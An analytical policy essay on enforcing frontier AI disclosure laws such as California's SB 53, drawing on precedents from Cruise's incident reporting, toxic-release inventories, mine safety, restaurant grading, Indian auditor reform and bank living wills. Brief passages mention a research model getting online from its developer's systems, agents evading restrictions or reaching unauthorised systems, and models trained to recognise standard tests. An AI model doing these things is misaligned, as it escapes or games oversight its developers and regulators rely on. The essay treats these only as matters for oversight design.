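Even a well-drafted definition of a reportable incident depends on companies giving a full account of what happened. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, failed to do so in 2023, and the authorities found out within weeks.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, under a standing order on automated vehicles. Its first reports described the collision but left out the dragging.

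California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had also shown it video only up to the first stop. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked for the full recording. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. Cruise disputed the department's account of the video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play regulators the whole recording, but that connection problems had probably interfered. They also found that staff hadn't mentioned the dragging.

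A year later, Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than these penalties did. It halted its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension.

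The authorities could detect the omission because Cruise didn't control all the evidence. The crash happened on a public street and left a woman injured, emergency crews responded, and more than one agency asked questions. The car had also recorded the dragging, so once an official knew to ask for the recording, it showed what had happened. The authorities could punish Cruise quickly because the company needed the state's permission to operate, and the department could suspend that permission without winning a lawsuit.

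A misleading incident report could also expose an AI developer to penalties under SB 53. The law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should cover many such reports, and the attorney general could argue that a report that omits the central fact doesn't satisfy the reporting duty. Each violation could cost a large developer up to $1 million, similar in size to Cruise's federal penalties. But California can't suspend a developer's permission to train or release models, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission.

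Omissions would also be harder to detect. In both the AISI test and the Cruise crash, an outside body held its own records and published an account without relying on the developer. When a research model gets online from inside its developer's own systems, there may be no injured person, police report or second agency. An official who suspected an omission would have to know which internal logs to ask for, and the attorney general would probably need a subpoena to get them.

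## When has disclosure changed behaviour in other industries?

Disclosure has improved safety in some industries and failed in others. American mines had fewer injuries after their owners had to put safety records in their financial reports. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles may not have reduced illness at all, although they were long the most celebrated success. The closest precedent for SB 53 is a group of state laws that made factories write their own plans for cutting toxic pollution. Those factories did cut pollution more than others, but they also had to publish how much they released every year, and AI developers publish no comparable figure.

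### Use and response

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, analysed eighteen American and international disclosure policies, including company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. They concluded that such policies can improve markets and public debate but are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". Often the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people it is meant for.

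In their account, disclosure works through an "action cycle". People have to notice the information, understand it and use it to decide things like where to eat or which shares to buy. The company then has to notice the change in their behaviour and respond by improving whatever the information describes. A later chapter of the book, *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, applies the cycle to newer systems in which users supply some of the information.

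Suppose a frontier developer reports that its model's safeguards blocked 94 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. A hospital choosing between two models would have to find that figure and compare it with the rival's, which may come from a different set of requests. The hospital also has little reason to care, because an attack would be about as likely to harm it whichever model it bought. If it chose the rival anyway, the developer would have to learn that safety was the reason. The developer could then improve its safeguards or, with less effort, switch to an easier test. Fung and colleagues warned about this kind of evasion when they wrote that a policy must keep ahead of disclosers' efforts to find loopholes.

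### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Manufacturing plants that make or use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The list began with about 300 chemicals and now has more than 600. The law doesn't limit what a plant can release, yet reported releases fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999.

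Journalists and investors did use the figures. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) examined whether the data published in June 1989 were news to either group. Share-price research suggests that they were news to investors, at least. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* summarized that research as showing unusually poor returns for dirty companies. Campa's *Press and Leaks* (2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their toxic emissions. In Campa's model, companies cut emissions in advance because they fear coverage, so disclosure could affect even plants that no newspaper mentions.

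It is much less clear that publication caused the 40 percent fall. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) cites two studies that found strong evidence of an effect and two that found little or none. The Clean Air Act regulates chemicals that make up about half of all TRI releases by weight, generally through technology standards, so plants would have had to cut many of these releases even if nobody had published them. The national totals are also hard to compare over time. *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of the TRI in the printed circuit board industry, notes that the inventory has added industries and chemicals since reporting began in 1987, so the totals understate how far releases fell.

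Some of the improvement may also have come from plants shipping their waste elsewhere, which improves the figure for their own site without reducing the waste they produce. One of the sceptical studies that Bui and Kapon cited found no effect on total releases, but found a change in the balance between what plants released on site and what they sent elsewhere.

Checking reported figures can make pollution appear to rise when it has fallen. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. For example, a plant might release 150,000 pounds of a chemical but report only 100,000. If inspections lead it to cut its releases to 130,000 pounds and report all of them, reported releases rise by 30 percent while actual releases fall by 13 percent. A rise in California's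 incident reports could likewise reflect more incidents or more complete reporting.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

The strongest evidence that disclosure can make people safer comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so researchers could measure what happened when companies repeated them in a document that investors read.

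Christensen, Floyd and colleagues found that safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11 percent at mines whose owners had to make these disclosures, relative to mines whose owners did not. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a version of the study covering 151 SEC-registered owners, in which citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent. Labour productivity also fell, as one would expect if mines were taking more care and not just keeping different records.

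The two measures support each other. A mine might report fewer injuries without preventing any, but a government inspector decides whether to issue a citation. The comparison has a weakness, because registered owners differ from other owners. Some other pressure on large, listed mining companies in the same years could account for part of the improvement.

An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, also provides evidence on the first half of the action cycle. It found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 percent when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues when a hazard could kill or seriously injure miners before anyone can fix it. For a company worth $100 billion, a fall of that size would be $390 million, far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

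This result suggests that where a company discloses something can matter as much as whether it discloses it. SB 53 lets a developer publish its framework and transparency reports on its own website, where few investors will look. A listed developer that had to report each breach of its framework in its financial filings might feel more pressure, even if the same facts were already online. But an imminent danger order gives investors an inspector's finding about a specific hazard. No official issues similar findings about AI models, and investors would learn much less from a developer's announcement that it has revised its framework.

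Dodd-Frank also requires listed companies to report on conflict minerals, whose sale can finance armed groups. These reports describe a company's supply chain, and readers can't easily reduce them to a figure that they can compare across companies. In form, they resemble a safety framework more closely than a list of citations does. Lawmakers have increasingly adopted supply-chain disclosure rules, but Maciá (2023) noted in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* that few empirical studies had tested whether such rules put any pressure on companies.

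### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants, based on health inspections and displayed on cards in their windows. An influential 2003 study by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to hygiene, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. These results seemed to show the whole action cycle, from disclosure to better public health.

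The study had a large effect on policy. It became central to *Full Disclosure*, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials and commentators cited the study's illness finding in 61 percent of the local debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

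Ho and colleagues began to doubt that finding while designing a randomized trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding county. Foodborne hospitalizations varied so much by chance that the trial would have struggled to detect even a 20 percent fall. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began. Hospitalizations in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling when restaurants posted their first grades.

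The original study had tried to rule out such explanations with two comparisons. In simplified form, it calculated:

> effect of grading = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

The first bracket removes statewide trends in foodborne illness. The second removes anything that affected hospital admissions in Los Angeles generally, since hygiene grades shouldn't change how many people have ulcers. The method works only if, without the grades, foodborne illness in Los Angeles would have followed the same path as in the comparison area. Northern California was a poor match because the outbreak had mainly struck Southern California.

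When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California instead, the effect disappeared. After grading began in Los Angeles, foodborne hospitalizations fell by about 17 percent both there and in the neighbouring counties, which hadn't changed their grading policies. Other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 percent in both places. Ho and colleagues also found that the original model left out a term that would have let the two types of illness follow different trends outside Los Angeles. When they applied the original method to the neighbouring counties as if those had introduced grades, they found nearly the same "effect".

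In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospitalizations in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of the state, but acknowledged that the difference was not significant when they compared the county only with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the policy might also have affected restaurants outside the county, for example if a chain improved its kitchens across the region after Los Angeles began grading some of them. This is possible, but the outbreak seems a simpler explanation, because it also accounts for the fall that began before 1998.

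Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may still have made restaurants cleaner. Newer evidence that disclosure affects both customers and restaurants comes from San Francisco, where researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced them by a further 9 percent, and a restaurant that received a warning was less likely to receive another.

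A better score is only useful if it measures something real. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems with grading in practice. In New York, inspectors differed so much from one another that the grades were unreliable, and the system distorted how the city used its enforcement resources. AI developers' test results could be similarly unreliable, since each company can choose its own tests and graders.

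The Los Angeles case also helps in judging whether a legal requirement adds anything to voluntary disclosure. Cities within the county could decide whether to make posting mandatory, and Ho and colleagues point out that the 2003 study found no statistically significant difference between mandatory and voluntary grading. Jin and Leslie had warned against reading too much into this, because restaurants may have expected posting to become mandatory. The largest AI developers were in a similar position before SB 53. They published frameworks voluntarily while legislators were debating whether to require them, so the prospect of a law may have influenced them.

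### When companies write their own plans

SB 53 has more in common with what scholars call management-based regulation than with a restaurant grade. The government makes a company study the risks of its operations and write a plan for controlling them, but doesn't specify a technology or a result. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), an early analysis, examined the use of this approach in food safety, chemical accident prevention and pollution control. SB 53 is stricter than the standard model in some respects. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) notes that such rules need not require companies to carry out their plans, whereas SB 53 makes large developers follow their frameworks.

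In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. The main evidence that such laws can work comes from *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007). Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared those covered by the laws with the rest. The covered plants reduced their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing a process so that it produces less waste.

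Bennear also checked whether the covered plants had begun to report fewer chemicals. A plant that uses slightly less of a chemical can fall below the reporting threshold, and its recorded releases then drop to zero even if its actual releases barely change. The outcome data still came from the TRI, so the study shares some of the TRI's weaknesses, but the reports on source reduction make it less likely that the whole improvement came from changes in reporting.

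Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut the average plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 percent. These programmes included technical advice, grants, awards and penalties for failing to report, so the figure can't be attributed to planning alone. Advice worked only for chemicals that the government didn't already regulate in other ways. Fees and reporting penalties worked only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If that pattern holds for AI, SB 53's fines would do more to enforce a promise to publish a report than a promise about how staff handle an unreleased model, which is harder to monitor.

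Having to write a plan may lead a factory to pollute less because its managers discover savings they had overlooked. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe a wood-products plant that introduced a formal environmental management system and found a way to recycle its wood chips, which reduced waste and saved money. But a lawsuit may have mattered more than the planning. They add that the plant's owner, Louisiana Pacific, introduced the system after the EPA had sued the company over unlawful air pollution.

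AI developers will find fewer savings of this kind. Better security for model weights also protects trade secrets, so a developer might decide to pay for it after a planning exercise. But holding back a profitable model because it failed a safety test mostly benefits other people. A planning law can help a company see what a risk would cost it, but it gives the company no new reason to care about harm to the public.

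A company can also write a plan without changing much of what it does. Coglianese and Nash asked whether firms under pressure to adopt management systems might write plans "that looked good on paper" and carry on as before. They found some reason for concern in research on voluntary environmental management systems. British facilities with these systems did better at procedural tasks such as keeping records and training workers, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions than similar facilities without them. American car assembly plants with the systems polluted as much as those without.

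Coglianese and Nash still thought the weight of the evidence increasingly favoured such systems. Several larger studies had linked them to lower toxic emissions, although others relied on managers' own reports of their plants' improvement. The British result is especially relevant to AI because audits and transparency reports tend to examine procedures, and a developer could hold every meeting and complete every review in its framework without making its models any safer.

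Regulators in some of these precedents also had powers that California lacks. Maine's *Code of Maine Rules* lets officials inspect a facility's pollution-prevention plan during business hours and require changes to it. The facility must update the plan every two years. The American offshore oil industry had only recommended practices for safety planning until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* recounts that the government then made those practices mandatory and required independent auditors to review the plans.

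Britain went further after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 workers in 1988. An offshore operator there must write a "safety case" for each facility, and the regulator must approve it. Norway doesn't require approval, but operators develop their plans with input from the regulator and the unions. In 2015 it was still too early to judge from data how well these systems controlled the risks of offshore drilling, perhaps partly because major disasters are so rare. SB 53, like Norway's system, doesn't require an official to approve the plan, but it gives employees and the state no role in writing it.

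In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for applying this approach to AI. They say fixed rules suit AI badly because the technology changes quickly and has many uses. They also say regulators would struggle to measure its results, because the outputs that matter can be too numerous, hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. Coglianese and Crum therefore want companies to look for risks continually, act on what they find and keep people in charge of the process. As evidence that this can work, they cite Bennear's study and a fall in foodborne illness after food companies had to adopt safety plans, but they stress that good results "are never guaranteed".

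Coglianese and Crum's proposal is more demanding than SB 53. They suggest that regulators could have access to a company's documents and training information, and that outside auditors could examine its plans. When an AI system poses greater risks or has caused problems before, they would consider requiring a regulator to approve the plan and review how it operates. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but none of the three states lets an official approve or reject a framework. Their argument therefore supports SB 53's general approach but does not show that California's version is strong enough.

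*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* explains that planning rules are most useful when an industry's results are hard to measure, its firms differ from one another and its technology changes quickly. But the same conditions make it hard for a regulator to tell good planning from bad, so a firm can do the minimum. Frontier AI's results are hard to measure and its technology changes quickly, but its firms vary less than those in food or chemicals, because only a handful of companies train the largest models and they do so in broadly similar ways. A small team of experts could plausibly learn enough to compare these companies' plans in detail, which would be impossible for thousands of factories.

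### What frontier AI has in common with the successes

The cases with the clearest improvements gave outsiders a figure they could follow over time. SB 53 doesn't require one.

| Policy | Figure outsiders could compare | Who produced it | Did behaviour improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Citations and injuries | Inspectors issued the citations | Yes; both fell by about 11% |
| Restaurant scores on Yelp | Hygiene scores | City inspectors | Yes; repeat warnings became less likely |
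| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of chemicals released | The plants | Disputed |
| State planning laws | Pounds released, through the TRI | The plants | Yes; releases fell faster than elsewhere |
| SB 53 | None required | Developers choose their own measures | Little evidence so far |

The planning laws are the most useful comparison. A state could read a factory's plan, and anyone could look up the factory's releases in the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) to see whether the plan was working. SB 53 gives the public a developer's framework but no comparable data on results. A reader who sees that a developer has doubled the length of its framework can't check whether its models have become less likely to help with a cyberattack.

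Some of the other conditions do hold for frontier AI. Journalists and watchdog groups already read the developers' documents closely, and there are few enough companies that they can follow them all. Developers can also respond quickly. A factory may need new equipment to cut its emissions, while an AI company can sometimes add a filter or restrict a feature within days.

The people with the most influence over developers may not use the information they disclose. Diners protect their own health by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but customers gain little personally by choosing the AI company with the lowest catastrophic risk. Investors have a stronger reason to pay attention, since a disaster could bring lawsuits and new regulation, but they may also reward a company for releasing a powerful model before its rivals. Employees may be the most promising audience, because they understand the disclosures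 better than most outsiders and a company has reason to keep its promises if breaking them could drive away its best researchers.

The rarity of serious harm also makes success almost impossible to demonstrate. Suppose frontier models cause ten serious incidents in the five years before a law takes effect and five in the five years after. If the law had no effect and each of the 15 incidents was equally likely to fall in either period, there would still be about a 15 percent chance that five or fewer would fall in the second. Bennear could detect an effect because 31,000 plants had releases to measure every year. Ho and colleagues struggled with foodborne illness, even though it puts many people in hospital every year, and the catastrophes that SB 53 targets may never have happened.

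Mine inspections are a model for a partial solution. Inspectors issue citations for hazards and violations that may not have hurt anyone yet, so citations regularly measure danger between accidents. For AI, outside testers could run the same hidden set of dangerous requests on every frontier model and publish how often the safeguards failed. They could also count how often agents tried to get around restrictions in a standard set of tasks. Customers and legislators could then compare companies, and developers couldn't improve their results by choosing an easier test.

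Companies would still try to improve the figure without reducing the risk. American fuel-economy rules set a looser standard for light trucks than for cars. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* describes how manufacturers responded by designing large cars to count as trucks, which greatly expanded SUV sales. An AI developer might train its models to recognize the standard test, or keep a model just below the computing threshold at which the test is required. Testers would have to change their questions regularly and compare the results with how models behaved in real use.

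Lawmakers can sometimes create the measurements they need. In 1990, Congress set up a trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain and required power companies to install costly equipment that measured their emissions continuously. This monitoring, together with stiff penalties, produced very high compliance. Nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe, but a law could require AI developers to keep standard records of events that computers can count, such as an AI agent connecting to a system it had no permission to use.

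## What makes a disclosure duty enforceable?

A developer is worse off for breaking its own safety framework only if the framework contains a testable promise, someone discovers the breach, an authority can act, and the penalty exceeds what the company gained. Vague drafting can prevent a case, and even a precise promise may go unenforced. California's SB 53 relies mainly on employees to reveal hidden breaches, and its maximum fine for one violation is what the largest developers take in within minutes.

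### Does the penalty outweigh the gain?

A company that cared only about money would keep a promise if:

> p(F + R) > B

Here p is the probability that someone detects the breach and the company is held accountable, F is the fine, R is the company's other resulting losses (from lawsuits and from customers and staff leaving), and B is what it gains by breaking the promise. This is a simplification, because a breach that becomes public can damage a company even if no official fines it.

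Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion has promised two weeks of outside testing before each release. It skips the tests, launches two weeks early and makes an extra $20 million in profit. If it has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the fine (F) and any other resulting losses (R) must together exceed $200 million to deter it. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so the other $199 million would have to come from R. Even if detection were certain, the fine would take back only a twentieth of the extra profit.

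| Company's annual revenue | $1 million fine (SB 53 maximum per violation) | $3 million fine (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 3% of turnover (EU maximum for larger providers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% of revenue | 0.6% | $15 million |
| $50 billion | 0.002% of revenue | 0.006% | $1.5 billion |

The European maximum fine grows with a company's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, so a probability of detection just above 1.3 percent would be enough for the expected fine alone to cancel the $20 million profit. The European Commission may fine a company much less than the maximum. The $10 million limit in an earlier draft of California's law would still have been far below the European maximum, at only 0.02 percent of the same company's revenue.

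The $1 million limit is less of a problem for paperwork. A developer gains little by publishing a transparency report a week late, so a modest fine may be enough to get the report out on time. The developer can gain far more by skipping a test or releasing a model that failed one, so deterrence in those cases depends almost entirely on R.

### Employees who report breaches

Outsiders seldom know that a company skipped a test or ran it on the wrong version of a model, but its safety staff often do. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect these staff when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation, including a failure to follow the company's own safety framework. An engineer who learns that colleagues skipped a promised test can therefore report it without having to show that the model was dangerous.

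An employee can report information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. If the company retaliates, a court can order it to stop while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees, which matters when the company can afford years of litigation.

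The law also requires large developers to share complaints made through the anonymous internal channel, and the company's responses, with officers and directors every quarter, except those the complaint accuses. Directors who receive these reports will find it harder to claim later that nobody told them about a problem.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product manager who notices that a test has disappeared from the launch schedule may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but the final version doesn't, although outside specialists may run some of the tests that a framework promises. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to journalists or watchdog groups, which have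 made most of the public accusations so far.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules of its own, but the state's general labour law partly fills the gap by protecting workers, including independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law.

None of this pays people to come forward. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 offers no reward, and the penalty for a single violation could never exceed that threshold. Many AI researchers own shares in their employer, so they could lose a large part of their savings, as well as their job, if they report a serious breach.

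From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The summary should give the first public indication of whether employees are using the law.

### Who can act on a breach?

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, creates no specialist unit to help California's attorney general check whether companies follow their frameworks, and it charges developers no fee to fund one. The attorney general already has broad powers to investigate, as his subpoena to OpenAI showed, but lawyers working on SB 53 must compete with the rest of a very large office for time and money.

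New York is better set up for routine supervision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad enforcement authority. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to questioning companies that have broken no law. However, the attorney general brings the lawsuits for the main penalties, so a good case depends on the two offices working together.

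The European Commission supervises and fines developers, and its AI Office can act without waiting for an employee to report a problem. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many worked on other things, such as promoting AI research. Comparable figures don't seem to be available for state employees working on frontier AI in California or New York, and the states' statutes don't set a minimum number.

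Private lawsuits could make up for a shortage of officials, but the three states leave little room for them. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their acts, according to Wilson Sonsini. California reserves the civil penalty for the attorney general but does not expressly bar private suits. A customer who lost money might therefore try to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. A court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to allow this, and the customer could recover only money the company had taken from her.

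### What happened when companies stopped choosing their auditors

An independent audit can raise the chance that a violation is detected without requiring an employee to risk her career. How much it helps depends largely on who the auditor has to please. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

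Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules had safeguards: the state recertified audit teams every two years, no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

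The trial covered 473 plants in two regions. The researchers left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

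Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit for particulate matter, when 59 percent were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

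Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The reform therefore probably worked by changing auditors' incentives, not just by bringing in more honest people.

The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor to ignore violations. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

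### Would the Illinois audits pass the same test?

Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, look more like Gujarat's old system than the reformed one. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 gives the comparison:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
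| How is the fee set? | By negotiation | Fixed in advance | By negotiation, but it can't depend on the result |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Very little oversight | Yes, a fifth of readings | Not required |
| Is there a reward for accuracy? | No | Yes, in the second year | No |

The Illinois act's ban on tying an auditor's fee to the result would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to find that the company "substantially complied". Illinois also lacks Gujarat's old limit on how many consecutive years an auditor could work for one client. The act doesn't specify whether its ban on financial interests covers an accounting firm that sells the developer tax advice or consulting.

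Illinois requires more openness. The audit report must name the people who took part, disclose conflicts of interest, explain the method and carry the lead auditor's signature, so an auditor who misses an obvious breach could damage its reputation. But outsiders will have trouble judging the audit's quality if the developer redacts important passages from the published copy.

There may also be few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, was more optimistic in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, pointing to a growing number of small specialist firms as well as the large international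 accounting firms. A shortage could even help independence, since a company with only two candidates can't easily replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, but an inexperienced auditor might miss a breach.

Illinois could adopt most of the Gujarat reform with few new administrative systems. It already plans to charge large developers a fee to cover the law's administration. It could collect the cost of the audits the same way and assign auditors from an approved list. In Gujarat, the pollution regulator approved the changes and had staff on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, so an ordinary government agency could run this kind of scheme.

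Repeating an auditor's work would be harder for AI than for pollution, which engineers can measure, because two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a company's safeguards were "appropriate". But they should agree on whether a promised test took place, which version of the model the company tested and what the result was. A second team could check a sample of those facts or rerun a few of the tests.

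Government approval of auditors wouldn't be enough on its own. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the bodies that developers hire to audit them, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Gujarat also certified its auditors, but almost three in ten of their readings falsely showed that a plant had passed.

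Honest audits would also have less effect if violations had few consequences. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. That probably explains why those plants cut their pollution most. Better auditing in Illinois would raise p, but the fine would remain at $1 million or $3 million.

### A regulator that can reject a plan

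Audits don't stop a developer from following a weak framework, but an adequacy review could, because it would let a regulator reject a framework for its content. American banks have been subject to such reviews since the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way. Living wills resemble safety frameworks because in both cases a company writes its own plan for a disaster that may never happen. But the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the banks' plans. If they agree that a plan isn't credible or wouldn't allow an orderly bankruptcy, the bank has to fix it.

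In April 2016 they reached that conclusion about five of the country's eight most important banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) gave the banks until 1 October to correct the problems. A bank that didn't correct them could face tougher rules on capital or cash reserves, or limits on its growth. If it still hadn't complied after another two years, the agencies could order it to sell parts of its business.

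The objections were fairly concrete. For example, according to firm-by-firm findings that the Federal Reserve published, Bank of America had not finished some projects its plan depended on, including work on liquidity (the cash it would need in a crisis).

Four banks fixed their plans on time, but Wells Fargo corrected only one of its three deficiencies. It still had to address its complicated legal structure and the services its businesses shared. The agencies therefore barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring non-bank companies, and said they would also cap the size of some of its businesses if a further revision failed (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). By April 2017 Wells Fargo had satisfied the agencies without being fined, and the Federal Reserve (2017) announced the end of the restrictions.

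The plans seem to have improved over time. *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted 58 less serious weaknesses in the eight banks' plans from the first round it studied. It counted 25 in the 2015 plans, along with 18 more serious deficiencies, and four in the 2023 plans, with no deficiencies. Regulators told GAO that the plans had matured, but regulators may also have become easier to satisfy. In 2019, the agencies also began to alternate full plans with narrower ones.

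It is less clear that good plans would help in a crisis. None of the eight banks has failed since 2016. Zhang (2026) wrote in the *Iowa Law Review* that nobody seemed to bother with living wills when a run on Silicon Valley Bank set off a wider panic in March 2023. In a speech published by the OCC (2026), a federal bank regulator, the speaker found no clear evidence that a separate set of plans, which the FDIC requires from insured banks, had helped the FDIC deal with large failures, and pointed to the losses from Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic. An adequacy review of AI frameworks might likewise produce much better documents without showing how a company would behave when a dangerous model was about to earn it billions.

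Still, the review changed more than the wording of the banks' plans, since the agencies wanted Wells Fargo to reorganise parts of its business. A similar reviewer could ask an AI developer what it meant by "sufficient" safeguards against biological weapons, set a deadline, and stop it from releasing more powerful models if it didn't answer in time. Adequacy review would then start to resemble licensing, which California's disclosure law was designed to avoid.

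### Could officials judge an AI framework?

The main objection to adequacy review is that regulators may not know enough to do it well. Bank regulators could measure a living will against the Bankruptcy Code and had seen many banks fail. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, and there is no agreement on whether a safeguard that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests is good enough. An official might approve a bad framework, which the company could then cite in its defence after an accident. Or the official might insist on a test that researchers had already abandoned.

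Reviewers don't have to know how to build a model to notice that a framework leaves out when a test takes place, or that it relies on a safeguard the company hasn't finished. The finding about Bank of America's incomplete projects was of this kind. Governments can also hire specialists, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute, and a fee on a handful of very rich companies could pay for them. Competing with those companies' salaries would be difficult, though probably not impossible for a team of a few dozen.

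Regulators can also learn from experience. By GAO's count, the bank agencies recorded no serious deficiencies in the earliest plans and 18 in the next round. They may have been reluctant to act at first, but by the next round they also had more experience and could compare the banks with one another.

A regulator could have a narrower power to send back any clause that nobody could test, without having to decide how much risk is acceptable. The company might respond with a precise but lenient threshold, such as xAI's 50 percent limit on dishonesty. Critics could at least see and attack the number, and an enforcer could prove a breach. This seems a more realistic first step than asking a new office to certify that a framework is safe.

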